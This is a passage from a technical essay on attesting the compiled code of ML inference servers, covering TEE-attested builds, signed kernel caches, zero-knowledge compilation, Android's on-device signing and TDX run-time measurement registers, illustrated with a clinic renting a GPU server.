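Results on random images are also weak evidence about deliberately chosen inputs. The researchers took the 100 most downloaded models that met their criteria on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and compiled them with PyTorch's unmodified compiler. For each model, they searched for inputs on which the top two scores were almost equal and checked whether compilation changed the prediction. They found inputs whose prediction changed for 31 of the 100 models.

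This rules out decision equivalence for 31 widely used models, including some with no tampering that the researchers knew of. It doesn't mean that 31 percent of models are unreliable in normal use, since few ordinary inputs are so finely balanced. It also doesn't show that the other 69 models are decision-equivalent, because the search may have failed.

The paper also shows that a model can pass tests before compilation and misbehave afterwards, even with an official compiler. In that case the source, weights and compiler can all match their published hashes. An auditor who tested only the uncompiled model could therefore approve it without detecting the misbehaviour. To accept S(D), the auditor needs a reason to trust the compiled versions, such as knowledge of who made the weights or tests of a compiled model.

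### Honest compilers that produce wrong code

A compiler can also make mistakes without any malicious input. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026), a compiler engineer, had AI models write a fuzzer, a program that generates random test cases, to test NVIDIA's ptxas compiler. The fuzzer looked for programs that behaved incorrectly after ptxas compiled them. It found 40 in three days, and about 80 a week later.

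Some of these failures probably share a cause. Random programs are also a poor guide to how often ptxas miscompiles real inference kernels, which developers test much more thoroughly. But many of the failing programs reduced to fairly ordinary sequences of instructions, which inference code might also contain.

Lebar found bugs at roughly the same rate in the LLVM compiler for AMD's GPUs. AMD had fixed five of them by the time the article appeared. Because that compiler is open source, users could apply those fixes immediately or write their own, while users of ptxas depend on NVIDIA for a corrected version. Either fix changes the toolchain, so the verifier has to replace its reference value for H(D).

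On August 25, 2025, Anthropic deployed a change meant to improve how its Claude models select each token. The change triggered a bug already present in XLA, the compiler that generates code for Google's TPUs, one of several kinds of chip that run Claude. The bug reached users, and Anthropic described it the next month in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The bug affected approximate top-k, which finds the k most probable next tokens but may miss a few in exchange for speed. After the change, it sometimes returned wrong results, but only for some batch sizes. A compiler setting that let XLA use higher precision than the program requested had also caused problems, because different steps could identify different tokens as the most probable.

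Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on September 4. It reversed the change for Claude Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing that users' reports about it fitted the bug. The engineers couldn't reproduce the bug on Claude Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. They then switched to an exact top-k operation with higher precision and worked with the XLA team on a compiler fix.

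Two other faults occurred in the same weeks, and each produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic said this made users' reports confusing and hid the causes (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). The company also acknowledged that its evaluations hadn't captured the decline users were reporting (Willison, 2025).

Measuring the inputs would not have prevented this incident. The source was Anthropic's own, the compiler was genuine, and every affected server could have reported the correct H(D). A reproducible build wouldn't have helped either, because everyone who repeated it would have reproduced the same bug. Once somebody has found the fault, a verifier can use the input measurements to identify the servers that combine the affected compiler with the affected code, and stop accepting their hash.

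### The same server with and without a cache disk

The three conditions can be applied to the clinic that wants to send scans to a rented server. The operator prepares a read-only disk image with the operating system, GPU driver, vLLM, PyTorch, Triton, the CUDA toolchain, the kernel source code, all settings and the model weights. The start-up script creates empty cache folders in protected memory, mounts no other disk and downloads no code. Triton's option for replacing kernels by hand is off.

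The server boots at 9:00 and reports a hash that begins with `7c1e`. It compiles and tunes its kernels at 9:02. The clinic can then reason as follows:

1. The signature and the random number show that the report is recent and comes from genuine hardware.
2. The hash matches the reference value, which an auditor calculated from the published image. The server therefore started with these files.
3. The compilers can read only the image and files that the server itself has created since 9:00. With separate evidence about the GPU, the list of inputs is complete.
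4. The compilers ran inside the TEE and passed their kernels directly to the GPU. If the isolation also covers the GPU, nobody outside could have substituted other code.
5. The clinic has reviewed the software and would accept any kernel that the compilers could produce from this source.

The clinic can conclude that the running kernels belong to S(D), even though it doesn't know their hashes. The conclusion will also hold if tomorrow's restart selects different kernels, or if Triton compiles another one at 11:30 because a request has an unusual shape.

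Now suppose the operator wants faster restarts and changes one line of the start-up script so that the server keeps its caches on a writable disk. The new image's hash begins with `a90b`. The operator publishes the image, the auditor calculates the same hash, and the server's report matches it.

When Triton needs a kernel, it calculates the kernel's key and, if it finds an entry for that key on disk, loads the cubin without compiling anything. The cubin may come from an earlier run, but the operator controls the disk whenever the server is off and could have stored a different cubin under the same key. The attestation would be identical in both cases.

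In terms of the build function, the clinic knows only part of D. Write m for the measured inputs and k for the contents of the cache disk. The possible artifacts are now

{B(m, k, n) : k is any disk contents, n is any noise}

Since the server loads cubins from the disk without checking them, this set includes any kernel that the GPU can run and the program can call. The hash `a90b` correctly measures the image, but it gives the clinic no reason to believe that the kernels came from the published source. The clinic's review of the compilers does not help either, because the server may not have used them. A reviewer could find the problem by reading the start-up script, but not by comparing hashes.

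The operator could fix this by measuring the cache before using it, or by accepting only signed entries. The operator could also encrypt the disk in a way that detects changes, with a key that only this measured software can obtain. If the disk started empty, every entry on it would then come from an earlier run of the same software. This is still slightly weaker than starting with empty caches, because an attacker who broke into the running server could save a malicious kernel to the encrypted disk, and the server would load it after the next restart.

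## Signing a finished build and attesting how it was made

An operator can build an engine once and copy that file to every server with the same type of GPU. The file's hash is the reference value. A server that reports the same hash has the published engine, so it doesn't matter that a second build would have given a different hash. The verifier still needs evidence that the engine was built from the published model and not an altered one. The operator can provide a signature on the file or, better, a hardware-signed record of the build.

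### Signed kernel caches

Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026) describes Model Cache Vault, a tool that stores a kernel cache as a container image, a standard format for distributing server software. A developer runs the model on one machine to compile its kernels, packages the cache folder, signs the image and uploads it. Other machines download the image, check the signature and unpack the cache. In a test with the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a machine with two AMD GPUs, a ready-made cache cut start-up time from 112 seconds to just over 62.

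The developer signs the build with Cosign and doesn't need to keep a long-lived private key. The developer logs in with a GitHub, Google or Microsoft account, and Cosign creates a temporary key, obtains a certificate, and adds an entry to a public log. Red Hat recommends signing an image by its hash rather than a tag such as `latest`, because the tag may later point to a different image.

A companion tool, GPU Kernel Manager, distributes these images across a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed together to run containers. According to its project page, *GPU-kernel-manager-operator*, it unpacks the cache into a storage volume, which the serving software reads as an ordinary folder. Signing is optional, but the developers recommend it in production. A third-party program, Kyverno, checks the signatures.

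A valid signature shows who published the cache and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show which source code or compiler the publisher used. If an attacker controls the publisher's build machine, the malicious kernels will also carry a valid signature.

Kyverno checks the container image, not the unpacked folder, and the cluster's administrator may control both Kyverno and the storage volume. The check therefore does little for a remote customer who distrusts that administrator. For that customer, measured software inside the server's TEE has to check the files itself just before loading them.

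Red Hat's signing extension for Triton works closer to that point, checking each file's signature when Triton looks up a cached kernel. When the developers overwrote part of a kernel with 4,096 random bytes, the program stopped with an "Invalid signature" error. The extension can't sign kernels while Triton is compiling them, so Red Hat recommends testing a cache first, then copying it to a new folder and signing the copy. The published example allows Triton to compile any kernel missing from the signed cache, so a server with that setting could run unsigned kernels even though every signature it checked was valid.

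### Recording a build inside a TEE

Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, propose running the build inside a TEE, so that the hardware can sign a record of what went in and what came out. Nobody has to repeat the build to check it, so it doesn't have to be repeatable. Their prototype works as follows:

1. The host computer starts a new TEE from a public disk image. The image contains the compilers and a small supervising program called the Enclave Client. The hardware measures the image.
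2. The Enclave Client starts a sandbox, a restricted environment inside the TEE.
3. A program in the sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and hashes them. The Enclave Client stores this hash and accepts no replacement for it.
4. The sandbox runs the build instructions. From this point on, the Enclave Client treats everything in the sandbox as untrusted.
5. The sandbox hashes the finished file and passes the hash to the Enclave Client.
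6. The Enclave Client asks the hardware to sign a statement containing all three hashes.
7. The build service publishes the file and the statement, and enters the statement in a public log that allows additions but no changes. The host then destroys the TEE, so nothing carries over to the next build.

Let P be the measurement of the builder image, R the repository with its build instructions, and A the finished artifact. The hardware signs

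(P, H(R), H(A)).

The verifier checks the signature and then compares P with the known measurement of the builder, H(R) with the hash of the reviewed source, and H(A) with the hash of the file they received. These checks take very little time.

The sandbox is necessary because a TEE protects the build from the host but not from other code inside the same TEE. The hardware measures the image at boot, before the build instructions run, and those instructions can contain any command. Without a sandbox, a dishonest developer could write a build script that compiles a backdoored program and then replaces the stored source hash with the hash of a harmless repository. The hardware would sign this false pairing of source hash and program because the builder had booted from the correct image.

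The sandbox keeps the script from reaching the stored hash. The script can still report a false hash for the finished file, but the verifier would notice that it doesn't match the file.

The statement proves that these build instructions produced this file, but not that the file was compiled from the source code. A build script could download a finished program and present it as the output. The hardware would still sign an accurate record, and only a reviewer who read the instructions would see the substitution. The verifier therefore needs a review of the instructions as well as the code, and should expect a fixed hash for everything the build downloads.

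In 2020, attackers got into the build server of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and replaced a source file during builds without changing the repository. SolarWinds then distributed the tampered software to its customers. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that attestable builds would have revealed the tampering through a changed measurement or a failed attestation.

### What an attestable build costs

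Without changing any source code, the researchers built eleven projects, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that still don't build reproducibly. They compared an ordinary sandbox on the host with the same sandbox inside a TEE and with gVisor, a hardened sandbox that intercepts every request to the operating system.

| Build | On the host | In a TEE | In a TEE with gVisor |
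|---|---|---|---|
| Clang | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| NeoVim, a text editor | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |
| XZ Utils, a compression tool | 16 s | 15 s | 69 s |
| All eleven projects, with downloads and configuration | 82 min | 94 min | 134 min |

Starting the TEE took another 42 seconds on average, a delay that a build service could hide by keeping some TEEs ready. With the ordinary sandbox, the builds took about 14 percent longer overall. With gVisor, the paper reports an increase of up to 68 percent in one place and 62 percent overall in another, but XZ Utils took more than four times as long to compile. Clang accounts for most of the total time, so the overall percentages mainly reflect Clang.

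The extra build time would matter little for large models, whose TensorRT engines can take minutes to hours to build. But the experiments used only CPUs, so they don't show how much longer a build that times kernels on a GPU would take.

### Checking the builder

The measurement P is useful only if the verifier knows what the builder image contains. A backdoored compiler in the image would produce malicious programs with valid statements. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first image with a reproducible build, but their prototype doesn't do this.

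*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a build system from the company Confidential.ai. Anyone can rebuild Kettle's virtual machine image from public source code and calculate the measurement that the hardware should report. Only the builder has to be reproducible, not the programs it builds.

This approach suits TensorRT because a builder image consists of ordinary files and can be assembled without timing any kernels. The image would have to include NVIDIA's closed-source libraries as prebuilt binaries.

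Kettle also keeps a more detailed record of the inputs. It hashes the source code, every dependency and the compiler tools, and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and changing any input changes the final hash. Kettle writes that hash, the hashes of the finished files and other details of the build into a document. It then places the following in a 64-byte field of the attestation report:

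SHA-256(document), random number from the person requesting the build

Each part takes 32 bytes. Because the hardware signs the whole report, the hardware's signature also covers the document. The Merkle tree lets a company prove that the build used a particular library without revealing the build's other dependencies. The signature traces back to AMD or Intel, whereas the prototype by Hugenroth and colleagues relies on Amazon's Nitro system, which runs partly on separate hardware cards.

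Kettle doesn't yet have an inner sandbox, though Arko and Asad plan to add one. Until then, a malicious build script that took control of the virtual machine could presumably get the hardware to sign a false document. This gap is serious for a customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator may submit the script. Such a customer should want both a reproducible builder and a sandbox.

### An attested TensorRT engine

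In the earlier ResNet example, TensorRT chose between two kernels by a margin of 0.1 µs. Suppose an attested builder receives the `.onnx` file, the build settings and a fixed version of TensorRT. It times the kernels, chooses "medium", and produces an engine whose hash begins with `52fa`. On another run it might have chosen "interior" and produced an engine whose hash begins with `e310`. The clinic doesn't have to predict the hash, because the signed statement links `52fa` to the model and settings that its auditor reviewed.

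Now the clinic knows exactly which engine it is dealing with, whereas measuring only the compiler's inputs narrowed it down to a large set of possible engines. The auditor can also test this engine, and the results will apply to other servers that report `52fa` and have the same runtime environment.

The statement must list any timing cache as an input, because the cache can contain executable code. The builder should load the cache and parse the model inside the sandbox, since a malicious file might exploit a bug in TensorRT.

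The operator could still run the build a thousand times and publish only the engine it liked best, perhaps one that gave a convenient answer in a borderline case. Every one of those engines would have a valid statement. If the builder released an engine only after entering it in the public log, a verifier could at least see how many attempts the operator had made.

The main practical difficulty is that the GPU must be inside the trusted boundary, because TensorRT has to time kernels on it. The Nitro enclaves used by Hugenroth and colleagues have no direct access to other hardware, which rules out their prototype as it stands. Kettle is a better starting point because it runs on virtual machines protected by AMD or Intel processors. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs need a CPU with a TEE as their host, and that the two exchange encrypted, authenticated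 data. The H100 does not protect the GPU's own memory, but NVIDIA added that protection in the next generation, Blackwell.

Kernel timings taken on a confidential GPU may also be unreliable. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report that NVIDIA restricts fine-grained timers in confidential mode because precise timings can leak secrets. CUDA's standard function for measuring elapsed time can return negative values. They conclude that autotuners' choices of tactics can't be trusted in this mode. They don't discuss TensorRT by name, but its builder would be affected if it uses that timing function.

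A builder could use an ordinary clock instead, as Asad and Grunseid did. But they found that submitting a kernel to the GPU took about 15.7 µs in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 µs outside it. Small variations in this delay could change which kernel appears fastest when the kernels are only 0.1 µs apart, though a constant delay wouldn't.

Poor timings would probably make the engine slower but wouldn't make the signed statement false. The operator could avoid them by timing the kernels on an ordinary GPU and giving the resulting timing cache to the attested builder as an input. Asad and Grunseid found almost no difference in the speed of the GPU's calculations, so the timings should carry over fairly well. The operator would have to stop the cache from storing compiled code, and the builder would still have to time any layers missing from the cache.

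An operator with three GPU models and two TensorRT versions would normally need six attested builds and six reference values, or fewer with TensorRT's compatibility modes. Some GPUs, including older ones, have no confidential mode, so an attested builder couldn't safely time kernels on them.

No published system appears to have produced a TensorRT engine or any GPU kernel in an attested build. The nearest recent work in machine learning concerns running models, not compiling them. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor inside a protected virtual machine. It checks the program's writes to memory and its indirect function calls, and records whether anything other than the requested operation affected the output. Requests took 1.07 times as long with decision trees and 2.13 times as long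 with small neural networks.

A monitor of this kind could in principle protect a build record without a separate sandbox. But Chantasantitam and colleagues insert their checks while compiling the program from source, so only NVIDIA could apply the method to TensorRT.

### Proving a compilation mathematically

In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) run the compiler in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which needs no special hardware. The virtual machine executes a program and produces a mathematical proof that it did so correctly. It records every instruction, register and memory access, and turns the record into a system of polynomial equations. The proof shows that these equations have a solution consistent with the stated input and output.

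The two parties first agree on a compiler, identified by its hash. The proof file contains the proof, the hash of the source code, and the compiled output. Ron and Monperrus tried changing the compiler, the source, and the output, and reusing an old proof with different source code. The verifier rejected every attempt.

The tests used ChibiCC, a teaching compiler of about 10,000 lines that translates C into assembly language. The inputs were randomly generated programs and files from two cryptographic libraries. The table gives the median for each group.

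| | Random programs (200) | OpenSSL (31 files) | libsodium (21 files) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source file | 2.4 KB | 1.9 KB | 1.2 KB |
| Ordinary compilation | 0.009 s | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Compilation with proof | 79 s | 81 s | 82 s |
| Checking the proof | 50 s | 49 s | 49 s |
| Proof file | 2.8 MB | 0.5 MB | 0.5 MB |

The largest source file was 83 KB. The slowest compilation with a proof took 979 seconds, and the slowest without one took 0.067 seconds. If these were the same program, the proof made compilation about 15,000 times slower. At that rate, a compilation that normally takes one minute would take about ten days.

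Ron and Monperrus argue that the producer has to generate the proof only once, while many people can check it. But in their experiments, checking a proof took thousands of times longer than ordinary compilation. Anyone with the source and the compiler could have recompiled the file and compared the results almost instantly. The method would be more attractive for long compilations that are hard to repeat, but generating proofs for those currently takes too much computation.

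The virtual machine can prove that a compiler followed its instructions, but not how long a kernel took on a real GPU. For a TensorRT build, the operator would therefore have to supply the timings or the chosen tactics as inputs. A proof could then show that the engine followed from those inputs, but not that they came from genuine measurements.

### When the source code is private

The methods so far assume that somebody the verifier trusts can read the source. For a private program, an attested build shows only that a file came from source code with a certain hash. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes adding an audit that also runs inside a TEE. The company receives two certificates, which contain the following:

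- Build: the source hash, the hash of the build settings and the measurement of the finished program.
- Audit: the source hash, the hash of the build settings, the hash of any private supporting material, the audit's settings and its result.

A verifier checks that both certificates have the same source hash and build settings, and that the program's measurement matches the one reported by the running server. If both checks pass, the server is running a program built from source code that received the stated audit result. The verifier does not need to see the source or the program, but the builder and auditor must be open to inspection.

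Imamura's prototype covers only the audit. It checks the syntax of a Python script and runs the security scanner Bandit. Kettle can build from private source. Before sending any code, the company asks the builder for an attestation report that also covers an encryption key. The company checks the report, then sends the source over a connection that only the builder can decrypt.

The value of an audit certificate depends on how the audit was done. A company could run many audits and show customers the most favourable result, so Imamura advises customers to specify the audit settings they require. The same approach can certify properties of private model weights, such as their score on a safety benchmark. However, an audit used to support claims about a TensorRT engine should test the engine itself, because compilation can change a model's behaviour.

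### Trust in the hardware maker

One objection to attested builds is that they replace trust in the build service with trust in AMD, Intel or Amazon. A customer of an attested server may not have to trust another company, since the server's own report already depends on such a manufacturer. But the builder's hardware matters more than any one server's, because a single false build statement could make every customer accept a malicious engine.

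Researchers have broken TEEs before, for example with the BadRAM attack, which alters a chip that describes a memory module to the computer. The attacker can then present the measurement of one TEE image while running another. Altering the chip normally requires physical access, but some manufacturers left it unlocked, so host software could change it. AMD fixed the problem with a firmware update.

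Hugenroth and colleagues reply that manufacturers usually fix such flaws promptly, and that the attestation identifies the firmware version. A verifier can therefore reject files built with vulnerable firmware, even if the flaw was discovered after the build. They also point out that stealing secrets from a TEE doesn't usually undermine a build of public source code, since an attacker has to interfere while the build is running.

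This reply works only if the attacker can't forge the attestation. Imamura cites the TEE.fail attack, which extracted signing keys by intercepting data on its way to the memory chips, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With such a key, an attacker could forge a report showing any firmware version, long after the build. Hugenroth and colleagues would respond to such a complete break by revoking everything built on the affected machines and rebuilding it on newer hardware, but somebody would first have to discover that the key was stolen.

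Arko and Asad exclude invasive physical attacks from Kettle's threat model. Hugenroth and colleagues consider attackers with physical access but assume the TEE withstands them. Imamura proposes running the builder on the premises of a neutral party with no reason to cheat, such as a cloud provider that tightly controls its data centres. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means trusting the machine's host as well as the hardware maker.

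Hugenroth and colleagues also propose avoiding reliance on any one manufacturer by having three builders build the same program on Intel, AMD and Arm hardware. If all three produced the same file, a verifier could accept it as long as at least one of the manufacturers was trustworthy. This requires a reproducible build, but three honest TensorRT builders could produce three different engines, so a mismatch wouldn't show that any of them had been compromised. Even if the builders used the same recorded tactics, their files might still differ. All three would also depend on NVIDIA's GPUs and libraries, so the comparison wouldn't guard against a fault in those.

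Reproducibility would also make it easier to recover from a security flaw. When a manufacturer revokes vulnerable firmware, the old build statements become invalid and the operator has to rebuild. Imamura notes that a reproducible program keeps its hash when rebuilt, so the operator needs only a new certificate. A rebuilt TensorRT engine will probably have a new hash, so the operator will have to install it on every server and give verifiers a new reference value.

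## Compiling on the serving machine and recording the result

A separate attested builder can sign an engine before any server runs it, but some code has to be compiled on the machine that uses it. vLLM, for example, compiles many of its kernels at start-up for whatever GPU it finds. Nobody outside the machine can know the hash of such a kernel in advance, but the machine can still record the hash as soon as it has compiled the kernel. Android phones already do something similar with their own system code.

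### System code compiled on each phone

Much of Android runs on the Android Runtime (ART), which compiles portable code into machine code for the phone. Google can update ART separately from the rest of the operating system, and the phone may then have to recompile its core libraries and central system process. The compiled code depends on the ART version and the phone's system code, so Google presumably can't supply a signed hash for every combination. The phone stores the compiled files on `/data`, its writable storage, where an attacker who took over the running system might replace them.

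Android's *On-device signing architecture* describes the defence, which arrived with Android 12. It uses a program called odrefresh, which compiles, and another called odsign, which hashes and signs. Android's Verified Boot checks both programs before they run. Each time the phone starts:

1. odsign runs as soon as `/data` is available and calls odrefresh.
2. odrefresh compares the compiled files with the installed versions of ART and the system code, and recompiles them if they are out of date.
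3. odsign hashes any new files, stores the hashes in a file called `odsign.info` and signs it.
4. If the existing files are still current, odsign checks the signature on `odsign.info` and compares each file's hash with the list.
5. If a hash doesn't match, the programs delete all the compiled files and build them again. If that also fails, the phone uses JIT compilation instead.

The hash of each file is the root of a Merkle tree. The Linux feature fs-verity builds the tree, marks the file as read-only and checks each block when a program reads it. odsign therefore doesn't have to read whole files during boot, and Linux detects later changes to a file.

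To prevent malware from signing its own list, odsign ties its signing key to level 30 of Android's boot, which is divided into numbered levels that only go up. By the time malicious code can run, the phone has passed level 30, and Android's key store will not use the key or create another one for that level. odsign rejects keys tied to any other level.

On some phones, the key store enforces this with a chain of keys:

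Kᵢ₊₁ = HKDF(Kᵢ, fixed text)

HKDF is a one-way function, so software that has K₃₁ can't work backwards to K₃₀. The phone erases each key when it moves to the next level, and the secure hardware allows only one use of the starting key, K₀, per boot. An attacker who had broken the file system's protections could still plant their own starting key on these phones. Newer phones prevent this with a type of key that software can create only during early boot.

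The phone itself checks the compiled files the next time it starts. It trusts Verified Boot, the key store and the ART compiler, but not its own storage or whatever ran before the restart. The design has no step for reporting the hashes to anyone else. An outsider would need separate proof that the phone had started the right version of odsign, and would then have to trust odsign to work correctly.

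### Compiling inside a protected virtual machine

Compiling early in the boot makes the user wait. Android's *Use cases* describes an optional alternative called isolated compilation, which runs before the phone restarts. By then the main system has been running for a while and may be compromised, so Android compiles inside a protected virtual machine and treats the main system as an untrusted client.

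The virtual machine runs only verified code. The main system stores the input files, but the virtual machine checks their contents against trusted root hashes it already has before using them. While the compiler writes its output, the virtual machine updates the output's Merkle tree in its own memory, so the main system can't alter a half-finished file unnoticed. The virtual machine signs the output only if compilation finishes without an error.

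The signing key depends on the software in the virtual machine and on settings such as whether debugging is allowed, so changing the compiler would give the virtual machine a different key. After an update, Android starts the virtual machine again early in the next boot to confirm that the signature came from the expected key. A compromised main system can't change the result of the compilation. It can make the compilation fail, but the phone then compiles during the boot as before.

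| | On-device signing | Isolated compilation |
|---|---|---|
| When the phone compiles | Early in the boot | Before the restart |
| What protects the compiler | No untrusted code has run yet | The virtual machine keeps the main system out |
| What the phone must trust | Verified Boot, the key store, the compiler | The same, and the software that isolates the virtual machine |
| What a compromised main system can do | Damage the files, which forces a rebuild | Make the compilation fail |

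A GPU server can likewise compile before it accepts any requests, or run the compiler in a separate TEE, like the attested builders described earlier. But the clinic is outside the server, so it also needs the hardware to report the result.

### Registers that software can only add to

Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, has registers for this purpose. At launch, Intel's software hashes the virtual machine's initial contents into a register called MRTD, and programs inside the virtual machine can later add to four run-time measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3 (Intel, 2025). The signed report, which Intel calls a quote, contains all five values.

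A program can't write a value of its choice into a run-time register. It can only extend the register:

new = H(old ‖ digest)

Here ‖ means joining two values end to end, and H is the hash function SHA-384. The register starts at zero, according to enclaive's *Attestation Report*. After three extensions it holds

H(H(H(0 ‖ d₁) ‖ d₂) ‖ d₃).

To hide d₂, an attacker would have to find a further digest that brings the register to the value it would have had without d₂. The hash function is designed to make that infeasible. Changing the order of the digests also changes the register's final value.

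In 2025, the security firm zkSecurity audited dstack, software for running containers in TDX virtual machines, and described how it uses the registers:

| Register | Contents in dstack |
|---|---|
| MRTD | Early firmware, fixed after launch |
| RTMR0 | Further firmware measurements |
| RTMR1 | The Linux kernel and the first files it loads |
| RTMR2 | The kernel's start-up options, including a hash of the main file system |
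| RTMR3 | Events during operation, such as the hash of the container configuration |

A verifier can calculate the expected operating-system measurements on an ordinary computer. RTMR3 is harder to predict because, as Phala documents, dstack also records an identifier that is unique to each virtual machine. Two servers with identical software therefore have different RTMR3 values, and a verifier has to examine the individual events. Applications in dstack can add their own events, so an operator could record kernel hashes in RTMR3 without changing the system. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* also lets customers extend RTMR3.

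In *tsm*, a proposal for a common Linux interface, Ortiz lists Arm and RISC-V as having similar registers in their designs for protected virtual machines, but doesn't list AMD's SEV-SNP. An operator with AMD hardware could put a hash of the log into the report's 64-byte field for user data, as Kettle does with its build documents. But an attacker who later took over the server could request a new report with a hash of an altered log, whereas they couldn't remove an entry from a run-time register. A virtual TPM, which imitates a security chip with registers that can only be extended, would avoid this problem if the operator can't tamper with it.

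### A server that records its own kernels

Suppose the clinic's server uses TDX. Its operator could combine these parts as follows:

1. At 9:00, the server boots. MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2 cover the firmware, the operating system and a read-only disk image, which contains the compilers, kernel source code, settings, weights and a small recording program.
2. At 9:01, software from the image checks the GPU's attestation report and sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU.
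3. At 9:02, a compiling process starts with empty caches. It compiles and tunes the kernels, saves the results and exits.
4. At 9:04, the recorder hashes each saved file, writes a line to a log and extends RTMR3 with the hash.
5. The recorder then closes the cache to writing and adds an entry to mark this.
6. At 9:05, a new process loads the kernels from the closed cache, and the server accepts its first request.

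The server runs step 6 in a new process. A process that compiled a kernel may already hold it in memory, and the recorder would then have hashed only a copy on disk. The saved results must also include the tuner's choices, which Triton doesn't keep by default.

fs-verity prevents changes to a file but doesn't stop somebody from deleting the file and replacing it. To close the cache, the operator should therefore also deny the serving process write permission to the folder and turn off further compilation.

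The log might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to their first four characters:

| Log entry | Digest | RTMR3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | `0000` |
| Matrix multiplication kernel | `4d1b` | `b5c4` |
| Attention kernel | `c802` | `1e97` |
| Tuner's choices | `93ee` | `d23f` |
| Cache closed | `f07a` | `68a0` |

The server sends the clinic this log with a fresh quote. To replay the log, the clinic starts from zero and applies the formula to each digest in turn. If the result and the value in the quote are both `68a0`, the log has every entry in the right order. If the operator had deleted the line for the attention kernel, the clinic would have gotten a different value.

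The clinic must also know that the quote comes from the machine it is talking to. In dstack, the quote includes the server's public encryption key, or a hash of it. Otherwise, an operator could forward a genuine quote from an honest server and receive the scans on another machine. The quote's timing matters too, because one from 9:01 would be genuine but wouldn't cover any of the kernels.

Linux has a general-purpose recorder called IMA, which logs the hashes of files as programs open them and extends a register in a TPM. *IMA Event Log*, in the IMA documentation, covers the case where a file is recorded while the server is preparing its quote. IMA always writes the log entry before it extends the register, so the log can have extra entries at the end but is never missing one. The verifier replays the log until the value matches the quote and ignores any remaining entries. A recorder for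 GPU kernels could follow the same order and load each kernel only after extending the register. Any extra entry would then belong to a kernel that hadn't yet run at the time of the quote.

IMA logs can grow to 100,000 entries on a busy machine, but a verifier can keep the last value it checked and replay only the new entries. IMA also flags a file as invalid if one program opens it for reading while another has it open for writing, which is a good reason to close a kernel cache before anyone uses it.

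### What the clinic can conclude from unfamiliar hashes

The clinic has no reference value to compare `c802` with. The other registers, MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2, match the published values, so the server started with the reviewed recorder and compilers. The recorder hashes only files that those compilers produced from the source in the image. The clinic can therefore conclude that `c802` is the hash of an attention kernel compiled on this server from the reviewed source.

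Whether it should accept that kernel still depends on the three conditions for relying on a compiler's inputs. A log entry doesn't make a bad compiler's output any safer. If the conditions hold, the clinic could have accepted the server without the log. The log tells it which of the many possible kernels this server is using, and that is useful in several ways:

- An auditor can ask the operator for the file, confirm that its hash is `c802` and test or disassemble it.
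- If somebody later finds that this kernel gives wrong results, the clinic can look up which servers used it, and when.
- If two servers return different answers, the clinic can check whether they chose different kernels.

The clinic's policy would then be a set of rules about log entries, with no list of hashes. It could accept any kernel digest logged before the cache was closed, and reject the server if a kernel was logged afterwards or if the log contains an unknown type of entry.

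The operator may want to keep the kernels on disk to speed up the next start. TDX offers a sealing key similar to Android's key for level 30. According to Intel, software in a virtual machine can request a key that depends on chosen measurement registers, if the installed version supports this. Early in the boot, the recorder could use this key to check a protected list of kernel hashes from the previous run. It would then erase the key and extend one of the chosen registers, so programs that ran later would get a different key and couldn't forge the list. The key works only on that machine, so after a move the server would have to compile everything again.

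Encrypting the disk isn't quite enough for this purpose. At the time of the audit, dstack encrypted its data disk with AES-XTS, which hides the data but doesn't authenticate it. An operator could also replace the whole disk with an older copy. The old kernels would be genuine, but they might include one that the clinic had since rejected. If the recorder hashes the cache again at every start, the clinic can see the replacement in the log.

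### What the log can miss

The register accepts any digest that software gives it. A malicious recorder could log the hash of a harmless kernel and load another, and the log would still replay correctly. The clinic therefore has to trust both the recorder and the operating system that supplies the files the recorder reads, and it can do so only because the boot measurements identify them.

Those measurements describe only how the server started. If an attacker exploits a bug in vLLM at noon, the measurements from 9:00 stay the same. A process with access to the GPU can send it a kernel from memory without using the cache, so the attacker's kernel may not appear in the log. The attacker couldn't erase the morning's entries, but they would no longer describe everything running on the GPU.

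An administrator may not need a bug to get inside a confidential virtual machine. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that the administrator of a Kubernetes cluster can normally open a root command line in one. A reviewer therefore has to check that the measured configuration forbids this.

Compilation may also continue after the clinic's check. *JITterFlip* (2026) describes how a server compiles code under certain conditions, called guards, such as a range of input sizes. When a request doesn't meet the guards, the server may choose another compiled version, fall back to a more general one or compile again. Only the last of these produces code that isn't in the log. The operator has several ways to deal with it:

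- The server can refuse such requests. This keeps the log complete, but some requests fail.
- The server can reopen the cache for a moment, record the new kernel and then use it. The clinic would learn about a kernel from 11:30 only when it requested another quote, possibly after that kernel had processed its scans. This may be good enough for an audit, but it comes too late to stop a leak.
- The operator can use software that doesn't need to recompile. *Detent* (2026) compiles its rules for selecting kernels once, and a new batch never causes it to compile them again.

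For the clinic, refusing is the safest choice if the operator can list the expected input sizes and compile for all of them before 9:05.

### What GPU attestation measures

The GPU produces a signed report of its own, and one might expect it to cover the kernels running there. NVIDIA lists what a verifier compares with reference values:

- the hardware configuration
- the firmware, including the video BIOS
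- the state of the hardware after initialization
- run-time states and configurations of the GPU
- the driver's microcode
- signed proprietary data, which NVIDIA doesn't describe further

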